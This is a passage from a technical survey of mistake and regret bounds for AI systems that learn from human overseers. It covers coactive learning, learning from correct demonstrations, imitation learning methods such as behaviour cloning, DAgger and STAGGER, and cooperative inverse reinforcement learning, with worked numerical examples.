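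If the hidden weight vector and each action's feature vector have length at most 1, the total loss stays below 13√p over any number of decisions. In the running example, the weight vector can have length up to √p, so the bound is 12.75p, or about 128. Every algorithm has a worst-case expected loss of at least p = 10 on this scale, so the upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor.

Such constants can determine whether a bound is useful. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reached the order √p a month earlier, but with a constant of 2²¹, about two million. With vectors of length 1, no agent can lose more than 200,000 in 100,000 decisions, so that bound guarantees nothing in an example of this size.

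An agent with a finite total loss could also keep making imperfect recommendations forever, with smaller and smaller errors. But a total loss of 128 means that at most 1,275 decisions can each lose more than 0.1. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) bounds both the regret and the number of mistakes for actions described by whole numbers.

### When the human only improves the answer

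An overseer may not know the best action or have time to look for it. Someone who corrects a machine translation, for example, usually fixes only a few phrases. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) proposed *coactive learning* as a model for this in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. The system offers an output, and the human returns a somewhat better one, which need not be the best.

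The guarantee depends on how much better the human's answer is than the system's. Feedback is *α-informative* if the human's answer closes at least a fraction α of the gap in value between the system's action and the best one. If the system's action is worth 2 to the human and the best is worth 10, then for α = 0.25 the human's answer must be worth at least 4.

The algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with all weights at zero and offers the action that scores highest under its current weights. It then adds the features of the human's version to the weights and subtracts the features of its own. It does not need α as an input.

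The proof compares two rates of growth. Suppose the feature vectors have length at most 1.

- Each update has length at most 2. It never points in the same direction as the current weights, because the system offered the action that scored highest under them. The squared length of the weights therefore grows by at most 4 per round, and after T rounds the length is at most 2√T.
- The inner product of the system's weights with the human's true weights grows in each round by exactly the value of the human's improvement.

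An inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so if L is the length of the true weights, the improvements add up to at most 2L√T. Each improvement is at least α times the shortfall, so the total regret is at most 2L√T/α. If the human's feedback sometimes improves the answer by less than α times the shortfall, the bound grows by the total deficit divided by α.

In the running example, L is at most √10, which gives a bound of 2,000/α. This works out to 0.02 per decision if corrections are perfect and 0.2 if they close only a tenth of the gap.

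Shivaswamy and Joachims show that no algorithm can improve on the √T rate in general, but their proof needs as many features as there are rounds. With ten features, the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues does much better. It requires only that the human's choice is at least as good as the algorithm's, and it bounds the total improvement of the human's choices over its own. With α-informative feedback, this implies that regret is at most 12.75p/α, where p is the number of features. For α = 0.1 the bound is 1,275 regardless of the number of rounds, compared with 20,000 for the perceptron.

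Another measure of an overseer's imperfection is Δ, the total amount by which their choices fall short of the best ones. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) proves a regret bound of order p ln T + √(Δ p ln T), so the overseer's shortfall adds a term that grows only as the square root of Δ.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether people give feedback of this kind, using records of 16 students who had each answered ten questions with Google. They moved the results that a student had clicked to the top of the list, and used relevance judgements from five assessors to compare the new ranking with the old. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries, worse for about 10%, and unchanged for most of the rest. The clicks were still informative when the experimenters had reversed Google's top ten results. This was a small study of an easy case, since clicking takes almost no effort.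 *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) adapts the same algorithm to a more demanding task, in which users slightly improve the path that a robot proposes.

### Correct answers without a verdict

When a task has only one right answer, showing it to the learner reveals whether the learner erred. But many tasks have several. If an agent drafts a reply to a customer and the overseer then writes a different one, both may be fine, so the overseer's reply doesn't show whether the agent's was wrong.

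Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. A question arrives, the learner answers, and the overseer shows one correct answer without commenting on the learner's answer. The learner has a finite set of candidate standards, one of which is the overseer's. Each standard specifies the acceptable answers to every question. The running example has N = 1,024 standards.

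The obvious method is a version of Halving. The learner gives the answer that most of the remaining standards accept, then deletes every standard that rejects the overseer's answer. But each error may eliminate very few standards. Suppose each question has two possible answers, A and B, and that on the first question all remaining standards except the true one accept A, and all except two accept B. The learner wrongly answers A, and the overseer shows B, which eliminates only those two standards. The same thing can happen on the next question with another two, and so on for 511 errors.

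Joshi and colleagues show that this majority rule makes at most N − 1 errors, which is 1,023 here. If the remaining standards have any acceptable answer in common, the rule gives it, and it must be correct. Otherwise, at least one of them rejects whatever answer the overseer shows, so the list gets shorter, though possibly by only one standard at a time.

A small change reduces the bound to log₂ N, which is 10. Each standard starts with weight 1, and the learner gives the answer whose accepting standards have the greatest total weight. When the overseer shows an answer, the learner

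- deletes every standard that rejects the overseer's answer,
- doubles the weight of every standard that accepts the overseer's answer but rejects the learner's,
- leaves the others as they are.

The total weight starts at N and never increases. The learner deletes the standards that accept only its own answer and doubles the weight of those that accept only the overseer's. The deleted standards weigh at least as much as the others did before doubling, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it. The true standard always accepts the overseer's answer, so the learner never deletes it, and its weight doubles whenever the learner errs. After M errors its weight is 2^M, so 2^M ≤ N. In the example with A and B, this rule makes at most two errors instead of 511.

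This is the same bound as for Halving, although the learner never finds out which of its answers were wrong. But the overseer has to show an answer every time, whereas in repeated inverse reinforcement learning the overseer gives a demonstration only after an error.

A softer update handles overseers who sometimes show wrong answers. For a suitable setting γ, the learner's errors are at most (1 + 2γ) times the overseer's, plus (log₂ N)/γ. If the overseer is wrong 1,000 times in 100,000, the learner makes at most 1,283 errors with the best choice of γ. The method resembles one from apprenticeship learning, in which an agent tries to match the features of a demonstrator's behaviour.

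Developers usually train language models on demonstrations differently, by maximizing the probability of the answers shown. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail even when there are only two candidate standards. Suppose one standard accepts 100 answers to a question, the other accepts 101, and only one answer is on both lists. The second standard is the true one, but the overseer always shows the shared answer. If the learner's model has the overseer showing each acceptable answer equally often, training selects the first standard, because its shorter list makes the shared answer more probable. The learner then answers at random from that list and is wrong 99% of the time, however many demonstrations it sees. The weighted rule would give the shared answer.

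The example depends on a poor model of the overseer. A serious weakness of the weighted rule is that it stores a weight for every standard, so its memory and running time grow exponentially with the number of parameters that define a standard. Its guarantee also covers only finite classes. For infinite classes and randomly drawn questions, *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives a dimension and shows that learning from demonstrations is possible when it is finite, provided the number of correct answers per question has a fixed limit. A different condition applies in the agnostic case.

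### Generating valid text

A language model has to produce new valid text after seeing only examples of valid text. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) study an abstract form of this task in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*. A language is an infinite set of valid strings, and the learner knows a class of possible languages. In each round, the learner outputs a string it has not yet seen as an example. An adversary then reveals a new string from the true language, but doesn't say whether the learner's string was valid.

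Earlier work on this problem measured when the learner makes its last mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues count the mistakes instead, and the two measures can differ hugely. Suppose there are two possible languages with a million strings in common. The adversary can reveal all the shared strings first, so the last mistake may come only after a million rounds. But a learner that also keeps to the shared strings while they last will make just one mistake.

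Kleinberg and colleagues get a general bound by turning the task into the one Joshi and colleagues studied. The "question" is the list of strings revealed so far, and the acceptable answers are the strings in the language that are not on the list. The same doubling rule then makes at most log₂ N mistakes on a class of N languages, which is 10 for 1,024 languages. Some classes of that size force every learner to make 10. For finite classes, the rule also achieves the best possible guarantee on when the last mistake occurs. Nobody has yet found a counterpart of the Littlestone dimension that gives the exact mistake bound for each class.

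The method extends to an infinite list of languages. The learner gives the i-th language a starting weight of 1/i² and doubles the number of languages it considers each round. If the i-th language is the true one, the learner makes at most 3 log₂ i + 0.72 mistakes. This means at most 30 mistakes for the 1,024th language and 60 for the millionth.

With an infinite list, however, a learner can't both make few mistakes and stop making them early. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a list on which the adversary's examples repeatedly force the learner to choose between a string from the current language and one from the later languages. If it picks a string from the later languages, the adversary can make the current language the true one, and the mistake comes later than the best known guarantees on the last mistake allow. If it always picks a string from the current language, each pick is a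 mistake for every later language. Any learner that meets those guarantees must therefore make at least i − 1 mistakes on the i-th language, or 1,023 instead of 30 for the 1,024th.

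## Apprenticeship learning: bounds for long sequences of actions

Many tasks require a long sequence of actions, each of which affects what the agent faces next. This makes learning from demonstrations harder, because one error can take the agent into situations that the overseer never showed it. For example, a good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to steer back from the edge of the road.

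Research on this problem is called *apprenticeship learning* or *imitation learning*. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats copying as ordinary prediction. It trains a policy to predict what the overseer did in each situation that came up in the overseer's own runs.

For the running example, suppose the 100,000 decisions come in 1,000 *episodes* of H = 100 decisions each. An episode might be one customer's case, from the first message to the final payment. Each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, so the total loss per episode is at most 100. Each episode starts afresh.

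### How errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the overseer in a fraction ε = 0.01 of the situations that arise in the overseer's own episodes, each H = 100 actions long. If errors didn't affect which situations came later, the policy would make about one error per episode. But *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the agent's expected loss can exceed the overseer's by up to H²ε, which grows with the square of the episode's length and is 100 here.

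The argument follows the agent up to its first error:

- Until then, it does exactly what the overseer would do, so it meets the same situations.
- The chance that it has erred by any given step is at most the sum of the error rates at all H steps, which is Hε.
- After an error, it may be in situations for which it has no training data, so assume that it loses 1 at every step.
- The extra loss at each step is therefore at most Hε in expectation, and over H steps it is at most H²ε.

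An agent can lose this much. Suppose that in each 100-step episode it is always wrong at the first step and right at the rest, and that the first error ruins everything after it. Its average error rate is only 1%, but it loses all 100 steps. If it instead has an independent 1% chance of error at every step, it gets through about 37% of episodes without an error, and its expected loss is about 37 steps per episode.

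### What recovery changes

The bound is much better if errors are easy to repair and the agent has a low error rate in the situations it gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, measure the difficulty of repair by u, the most that one wrong action can add to an episode's loss if the overseer takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is now the agent's error rate in its own episodes, its extra loss is at most uHε.

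The proof uses a policy in which the agent controls the first t steps of an episode and the overseer controls the rest. This is the overseer's policy when t = 0 and the agent's when t = H. Giving the agent one more step raises the expected loss by at most u times the chance that it errs at that step. Over all H steps, the increase is at most uHε.

With u = 1, the bound for H = 100 and ε = 0.01 is 1 instead of 100. If an error adds up to 5 to the total loss before the overseer repairs it, the bound is 5. If an error ruins the rest of the episode, u can be as large as 100, which brings the bound back to 100.

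*Feedback in Imitation Learning* describes environments in which the overseer could undo any error with a single action, but behaviour cloning can lose on the order of H²ε. The overseer never enters the bad state, so the demonstrations don't include the action that leaves it, and the agent may stay there until the episode ends. In a second environment, where recovery takes k steps, an agent that has learned to recover loses on the order of kHε.

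By the same reasoning, the guarantees for Halving and Hedge carry over as long as the overseer corrects every decision as it happens. Those guarantees hold for any sequence of situations, including one caused by the agent's own errors. If one of the 1,024 rules always agrees with the overseer, Halving makes at most 10 errors in all 100,000 decisions, and each error adds at most u to the loss. Even if every error ruins the rest of its episode, the total extra loss is at most 1,000, or 1 per episode. With Hedge, if the best rule makes B errors, the expected extra loss is at most u(B + 589).

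These figures depend on the restart after each episode, which limits the damage from one error to 100. Without restarts, a single error could spoil every later decision.

### DAgger

It is demanding for a person to correct an agent at every step in real time, and developers usually train policies in batches. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", for this way of working:

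1. Train a first policy on episodes that the overseer carried out.
2. Run the current policy for some new episodes.
3. Ask the overseer which action they would have taken in each situation that came up.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train the next policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best on new episodes.

The overseer may also take some actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with irrelevant situations.

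The guarantee comes from treating each round as one decision in an online learning problem. The learner chooses a policy, and the loss of any candidate is its rate of disagreement with the overseer in the situations that the chosen policy reached. Let ε be the average loss of the best fixed candidate in hindsight, and let γ be the learner's average regret. The chosen policies then have an average loss of at most ε + γ, so at least one of them disagrees with the overseer at a rate of at most ε + γ in the situations it reaches itself. The recovery bound applies to this error rate, so that policy's extra loss is at most uH(ε + γ) per episode.

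The recovery bound lets us use ordinary regret to compare the learner with an overseer who runs the whole episode, but it introduces a factor of u.

Training on all the data so far means following the policy that would have done best on it. This has low regret for only some loss functions, but any algorithm with sublinear regret can replace it. Suppose Hedge updates its weights on the 1,024 rules once per episode and draws a rule independently at each step. After 1,000 episodes, γ is at most 0.059, which adds at most 5.9u to the loss per episode. Updating after every decision would reduce this bound to 0.59u.

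Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from a human driver, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover. DAgger collected one lap per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the planning program it copied always jumped well before reaching one.

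DAgger's analysis assumes that each round can start new episodes under the same conditions as before. The kart experiment had a similar reset, since the game put the kart back in the middle of the track whenever it fell. The theory also requires far more data than the experiments used. For H = 100 and u = 1, the finite-sample version needs on the order of 10,000 rounds, times a logarithmic factor.

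Like any regret bound, this one is only as good as its comparator, whose error rate is ε. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly notes that adding corrections to the dataset helps only when they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

### Matching features instead of actions

DAgger requires an overseer who will answer questions about the situations the agent encounters. The method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) needs only demonstrations and a way for the agent to try out policies, such as a simulator. Like the work on repeated inverse reinforcement learning, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with hidden weights.

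Suppose there are p = 10 features, each between 0 and 1 at every step, and the hidden weights are non-negative and add up to 1. A policy's value then depends only on its average for each feature. If the agent's ten averages are all within 0.05 of the overseer's, its average reward per step is also within 0.05, whatever the weights are. The agent doesn't have to copy individual actions or work out the weights.

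Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the weights under which the overseer beats all the agent's policies so far by the largest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the agent's policies, and repeats. Once the margin is small, some mixture of these policies nearly matches the overseer's averages.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast this as a game between the agent and an adversary who chooses the weights. The adversary uses multiplicative weights, the method behind Hedge, with features in place of rules. In each round:

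1. The adversary sets a weight for each feature, starting with equal weights.
2. The agent computes the best policy for those weights.
3. The adversary compares the policy's feature averages with the overseer's. It lowers the weight of features on which the agent is ahead, relative to those on which it is behind.

Call the agent's average on a feature minus the overseer's its *lead*, which is negative if the agent is behind. The agent's policy is the best one for the current weights, and the overseer's policy was also available, so the weighted average of the leads is never negative. For the adversary, a lead is a loss. Leads range from −1 to 1, twice the range that Hedge's bound assumes, so over J rounds the adversary's average regret is at most √(2 ln p / J). This limits how far the lead on any single feature can fall below the weighted average. On every feature, the agent's average lead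 over the J rounds is therefore at least

−√(2 ln p / J).

The agent can now pick one of its J policies at random at the start of each episode. The adversary's regret bound then implies that, for any hidden weights, the agent's expected reward per step is at most √(2 ln p / J) below the overseer's. With ten features (p = 10), 461 rounds guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1 per step. Guaranteeing at most 0.01 per step, or 1 per episode, takes about 46,000 rounds.

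These rounds are computations and require no work from the overseer, but demonstrations are needed to estimate the overseer's averages. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,521 demonstrated episodes are enough to estimate all ten to within 0.05 with 99% probability. The estimation error can count twice, once when the adversary sets the weights and once in the final comparison. Together with 461 rounds, this guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.2 per step, or 20 per episode. That is a weak guarantee for so many demonstrations, but the bound per episode grows only linearly with H, because the agent measures its own policies in the situations they lead to.

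Unlike a method that copies actions, this one can also outperform the overseer. If some policy scores higher than the overseer on every feature, it is better for any non-negative feature weights, and the guarantee improves by the policy's smallest margin across the features.

However, the agent has to solve a complete planning problem in every round. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this easier by starting the agent in situations taken from the demonstrations. In the worst case, though, the loss of both its basic algorithms still grows with the square of H.

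### Counting the episodes that go worse

*Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian, Littman and Diuk, 2010) proposes a guarantee that limits, with high probability, the number of episodes in which the agent's policy is worse than the overseer's by more than a set tolerance. The agent attempts each episode first. If the overseer, who need not be optimal, could have done better, they then demonstrate a run from the same starting point.

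Walsh and colleagues connect this measure to mistake bounds and the KWIK framework. A simplified case shows why the overseer's help matters so much. Suppose an action works only when certain of 20 possible conditions hold, and the agent knows everything else about its environment. A KWIK learner is not allowed to be wrong, so it may have to admit ignorance about more than a million combinations of conditions, each of which could be the first in which the action works.

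With demonstrations, the agent can start by assuming that the action requires all 20 conditions. It then plans the best run its current assumptions allow. If the overseer's run is better, the action must have worked at some point without one of the assumed conditions, and the agent can drop that condition. It never drops a condition that is required, so its plans always work. The agent therefore does worse than the overseer in at most 20 episodes.

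### How much of the loss is unavoidable

The H²ε bound is tight for a policy with a given error rate, but this doesn't prove that every learner must lose that much. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behaviour cloning becomes perfect after a single demonstration in Ross and Bagnell's own example. They ask instead how much any learner must lose after m demonstrated episodes.

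In their setting there are S possible situations, and the right action may also depend on the step, so the agent has to learn a table with S × H entries. They prove that in some environment every learner loses on the order of SH²/m per episode, up to the maximum of H. Most situations in this environment are rare. At each step, each rare situation comes up with probability about 1/m, so about 37% of them are missing from the demonstrations for that step. When the agent reaches one of these, it has to guess, and a wrong guess leads to a dead end where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

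For S = 100, two possible actions and 10,000 demonstrated episodes, every learner loses at least 8.6 per episode in this construction, even though the overseer has already demonstrated a million decisions. Behaviour cloning is close to the best possible here, since Rajaraman and colleagues' analysis guarantees that it loses at most about 44 per episode.

Asking the overseer questions doesn't help in this environment. Rajaraman and colleagues let the learner run m episodes itself and ask for the overseer's action in any situation it reaches. But if it departs from the overseer's action, it lands in the dead end and learns nothing more in that episode. It learns the most by following the overseer at every step, which produces the same data as m demonstrations. DAgger therefore cannot beat behaviour cloning in the worst case.

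Knowing how actions lead to new situations does help, because the agent can plan its way back after an error. For a deterministic overseer, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm whose loss is at most on the order of SH^(3/2)/m. This reduces the dependence on H by a factor of √H, which is 10 in the running example. Even with this knowledge, no algorithm can do better than SH/m.

### When copying loses nothing to interaction

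Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that behaviour cloning can do much better than the H²ε bound when it uses *log loss*, which penalizes a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the overseer's action. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, restate the result for a deterministic overseer whose policy belongs to a class of N candidates. After m demonstrated episodes, the loss in reward is at most on the order of R ln N / m, where R is the largest total reward possible in an episode.

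When all the candidates are deterministic, for example, minimizing log loss means keeping only those that match every demonstrated action.

- Suppose a candidate has probability q of departing from the overseer's actions somewhere in an episode. It survives m demonstrations with probability (1 − q)^m, which is at most e^(−qm).
- There are N candidates, so with 99% probability every survivor has q of at most ln(100N)/m.
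- If the agent never departs from the overseer's actions in an episode, it earns exactly what the overseer would. Otherwise, it loses at most R.

The expected loss is therefore at most R ln(100N)/m. With N = 1,024 rules, R = 100 and m = 1,000 demonstrated episodes, the bound is about 1.2 per episode, even if every error ruins the rest of its episode.

This is consistent with the H²ε bound, which takes ε as given. A demonstration of 100 decisions offers 100 chances to detect a bad rule, so after m demonstrations ε is on the order of ln N/(Hm), which cancels one factor of H. If the only reward is one point for success at the end of the episode, then R = 1 and the other factor disappears too.

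The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues is also consistent with this bound. Their table has a separate entry for every situation at every step, so with two actions ln N is SH ln 2. Putting this into the bound with R = H gives the order SH²/m again. The extra factor of H comes from learning different behaviour for each step, and an agent that uses one rule throughout the episode avoids it.

Li and Zhang say that the analysis by Foster, Block and Misra also implies that interactive methods cannot improve on cloning in general if effort is measured in demonstrated episodes. The older claim that interaction is necessary depends on different assumptions. One is that the class contains no policy that matches the overseer, so ε stays above zero no matter how many demonstrations there are. Interaction can also be worthwhile if each answer from the overseer takes effort and errors are easy to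 repair. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues that noise in the overseer's answers may be another reason to use interaction.

### Paying by the answer

Li and Zhang's algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAGger that asks about only one situation in each episode, chosen at random. They again assume that the overseer is deterministic and that the class contains the overseer's policy. After k questions, with 99% probability, the loss per episode is at most

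uH(ln N + 2 ln 100)/k.

In the running example, one question in each of the 1,000 episodes gives a bound of 1.6u. The comparison with cloning depends on u, the cost of recovering from an error:

| Method | Answers from the overseer | Bound if u = 1 | Bound if u = 10 | Bound if u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 1,000 demonstrated episodes | 100,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cloning, 10 demonstrated episodes | 1,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |
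| STAGGER, one question per episode | 1,000 | 1.6 | 16 | no guarantee |

When mistakes are easy to recover from, STAGGER's guarantee is nearly as good as that of cloning with a hundred times as many answers. But answering a question about an isolated situation may take more effort than one step of a demonstration, because the overseer first has to understand it. By Li and Zhang's estimate, asking is still better if a question takes much less than R/u times the effort of a demonstrated decision. The agent also has to run all 1,000 episodes while it is still learning, and the analysis includes no penalty for running them.

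Li and Zhang compared the two methods on four simulated robot-control tasks with 1,000 steps per episode. STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many answers, though it gained less on the easier ones. The overseer in these tests was a trained neural network, which doesn't get tired or lose track of the context as a person might.

Li and Zhang's hybrid method combines demonstrations and questions. It discards every policy that contradicts a demonstration, then uses questions to choose among the rest. Its guarantee is not much worse than the better of the two separate guarantees, and in some environments the hybrid does far better than demonstrations or questions alone.

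One such environment resembles a walk along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong step ruins the rest of the episode. Occasionally the path leads onto a safe slope. A wrong step there takes the agent to a rest area, which it can leave only if it knows how. The overseer never enters the rest area, so an agent that only clones the overseer may get trapped there. An agent that only asks questions keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned much about the edge. With enough demonstrations to cover the edge, the hybrid agent needs only a few questions about the rest area to match the overseer.

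### When the agent cannot represent the overseer's policy

Agents are often simpler than the people or systems they copy, so their policy class may contain no perfect match. The difference between H²ε and uHε then matters again. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that interactive methods do better because, during training, the agent sees the situations its own actions lead to and can learn to recover from its mistakes. But *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that when the environment offers no way to recover, every method can lose on the order of H²ε.

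Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) found another advantage of interaction in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* The agent may not need to represent the overseer's policy, and can use a class of *value functions* instead. The overseer's value function gives the expected total reward from each action if the overseer takes over afterwards. This function can be much simpler than the policy because it ignores how the overseer chooses between equally good actions.

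The OVI algorithm learns the first step of an episode, then the second, and so on. At each step it runs the policy learned so far and asks for the overseer's action in the situations it reaches. It then repeatedly picks the value function that rates the overseer's actions highest relative to OVI's own, and uses a multiplicative update like Hedge's to shift its action probabilities towards the actions that this function rates highly. The number of questions depends on the logarithm of the number of value functions, not on the size of any policy class.

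Demonstrations alone cannot achieve this. Viano and colleagues prove that in a family of two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, the number of demonstrations required still grows with the number of situations. The agent also needs more than a description of which outcomes are good. Joshi and colleagues showed that a finite list of possible standards is enough for tasks with a single answer. Such a list is not enough for tasks with two steps, even if the agent may ask questions, because the agent can't tell from a standard for outcomes which first action leads to a good one.

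Viano and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a larger one on four simple control tasks. Cloning and DAgger did well when the networks were the same size. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI still performed well with layers of two neurons instead of 64. But OVI's guarantee is far from practical. For H = 100, a total reward between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound on the number of questions is around 10¹⁴, before logarithmic factors. A variant that reuses the overseer's answers reduces this to about 10⁸.

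## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: bounds when human and machine act together

In the settings so far, the overseer only supplies information, in the form of corrections, demonstrations or answers. But people often work on the same task as the agent, so each of their actions both gets something done and gives the agent evidence about what they want. Someone making coffee beside a new household robot might stop to point out the spare beans, even though this delays the coffee.

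*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game in which a human and an agent share one reward. Many researchers now call such a game an *assistance game*.

### The game

A parameter θ describes what the human wants, such as how much they value speed over cost. The human knows θ, but the agent has only a *prior*, a probability for each possible value, which the human also knows. At each step, both players see the current situation and choose an action, then see what the other did. The two actions determine the next situation and the reward, which is computed with the true θ and is the same for both players.

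The agent helps satisfy the human's desires rather than adopting them as its own. If a person's morning behaviour suggests they want coffee, the agent should bring them coffee, not want to drink it. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn, without a separate objective for either.

Finding the best pair of policies for two players who know different things is usually extremely hard, because each has to reason about everything the other may have seen. An assistance game is easier because the human has only one secret, and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single decision-maker. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator

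- gives the agent an action,
- gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ,
- sees which action the human takes, and updates the probabilities of the different values of θ.

This is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The state here consists of the situation and θ. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current situation and the agent's current belief about θ.

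The reduced problem can still be very large. If θ is one of the 1,024 thresholds in the running example and the human has two possible actions, the coordinator has 2^1,024 rules to choose from at every step.

### Why an expert demonstration may not be the best one

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the human demonstrates whatever earns the most reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that a human who wants to help the agent may do better by demonstrating something else.

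The human first makes two items, which can be two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The agent then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An expert who ignores the agent makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. Suppose the agent expects such an expert, but θ is 0.49:

| Human makes | Human's items are worth | Agent then makes | Agent's items are worth | Total |
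|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10 from the agent's better-informed choice. Making one of each is worth 51 in total, and making two staples is worth 92(1 − θ), so teaching gives a higher total whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. Averaged over all values of θ, though, the total rises only from 69 to 69.27, and it would reach only 69.28 if the agent knew θ.

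Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot moving around a grid. The reward in each cell is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and the robot doesn't know the weights. For the first half of an episode, a simulated human steers the robot from the centre of the map. The robot estimates the weights from this path, then acts on its estimate from a random starting cell.

The experiment compared two simulated humans on the same 500 random sets of weights. The expert headed straight for the best cell and stayed there. The teacher gave up some reward to choose a path whose features were closer to what the robot would expect from someone with the true weights, which could mean visiting several good areas. The robot lost less reward after the teacher's demonstrations, and its estimates were better on two other measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 throughout). On those two measures, the teacher's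 advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10.

The teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret its path, which a real person would not. The robot did best when it expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many sets of weights that have the same best path.

### An optimum for a known prior

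The reduction to a POMDP identifies the highest expected reward under a prior that both players know. This is an optimality result, not a regret bound. It averages over θ instead of holding for every θ, and it doesn't limit the number of errors. If the prior gives the true θ very little weight, the optimal pair of policies may do badly for that human. By contrast, the ellipsoid bound for repeated inverse reinforcement learning holds for every set of weights in the allowed range.

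The result also assumes that the two players can agree on their policies before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow the human's policy, although knowing that policy might help to train people as teachers.

### When one exchange is enough

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a block-building task to show that an agent can be impossible to correct if it treats the human as an expert working alone. Two blocks are in place, and the human and the robot will each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A, and the robot's prior probability for A is q.

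Someone building alone would have to start at the side for A, but could start with either block for B. If the human places a block at the side, Bayes' rule raises the probability of A from q to 2q/(1 + q). For q = 0.2 that is 1/3, so the robot places its block on top and completes B. Placing a block on top doesn't help the human, because it convinces the robot that the goal is B. The human therefore cannot get shape A whenever q is below 1/3.

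A robot that expects the human to teach can avoid this. The first robot occasionally chooses the worse action. If a human who wants B places a block on top, that robot is certain that the goal is B, but a block at the side leaves it unsure and more likely to choose wrongly. A careful human who wants B will therefore place the block on top, so a block at the side can only mean that the human wants A. A robot that reasons this way is certain of the goal after one action, for any q above zero.

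Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies if each goal has an action that signals only that goal, and signalling doesn't reduce the human's reward. The team then gets as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Once the robot can evaluate each pair of actions for each goal, the extra computation takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

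These conditions are strict. Each goal needs its own action, so two answers are too few for the 1,024 thresholds. The paperclip game also falls outside the class because teaching can slightly reduce the human's reward. The certainty depends on a human who almost never errs and who reasons as the robot expects. A person who isn't trying to teach may mislead the robot.

### When the human is still learning

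People don't always know what they want before they have tried it. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a human who learns from experience. A *multi-armed bandit* is a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The human suggests an option, based on the rewards so far.
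2. The agent sees the suggestion and chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees the chosen option and its reward. The agent never sees the reward.

Regret is the total by which the average rewards of the chosen options fall short of the best option's.

Helping is easy if the human knows the best option and errs only at random. Suppose an agent has four ways to handle each request, and the human independently suggests the best one 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. If the agent always chooses the most frequent suggestion so far, then by the bound of Chan and colleagues it makes at most 88 wrong choices in expectation, over any number of decisions T. In an ordinary bandit, even the best algorithm's regret grows with log T.

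The same agent can fail completely if the human is still learning. Suppose a familiar option always gives a reward of 0.5, and a new one gives 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. The human tries the new option first and then always suggests whichever has the better average so far. If the first try gives nothing, which happens 30% of the time, the human suggests the familiar option forever. An agent that follows the most frequent suggestion, with ties going to the latest, then never tries the new option again. Over 100,000 decisions, it loses about 20,000 in expected reward compared with always choosing the new option. The overall expected regret is therefore at least about 6,000, and it grows in proportion to T.

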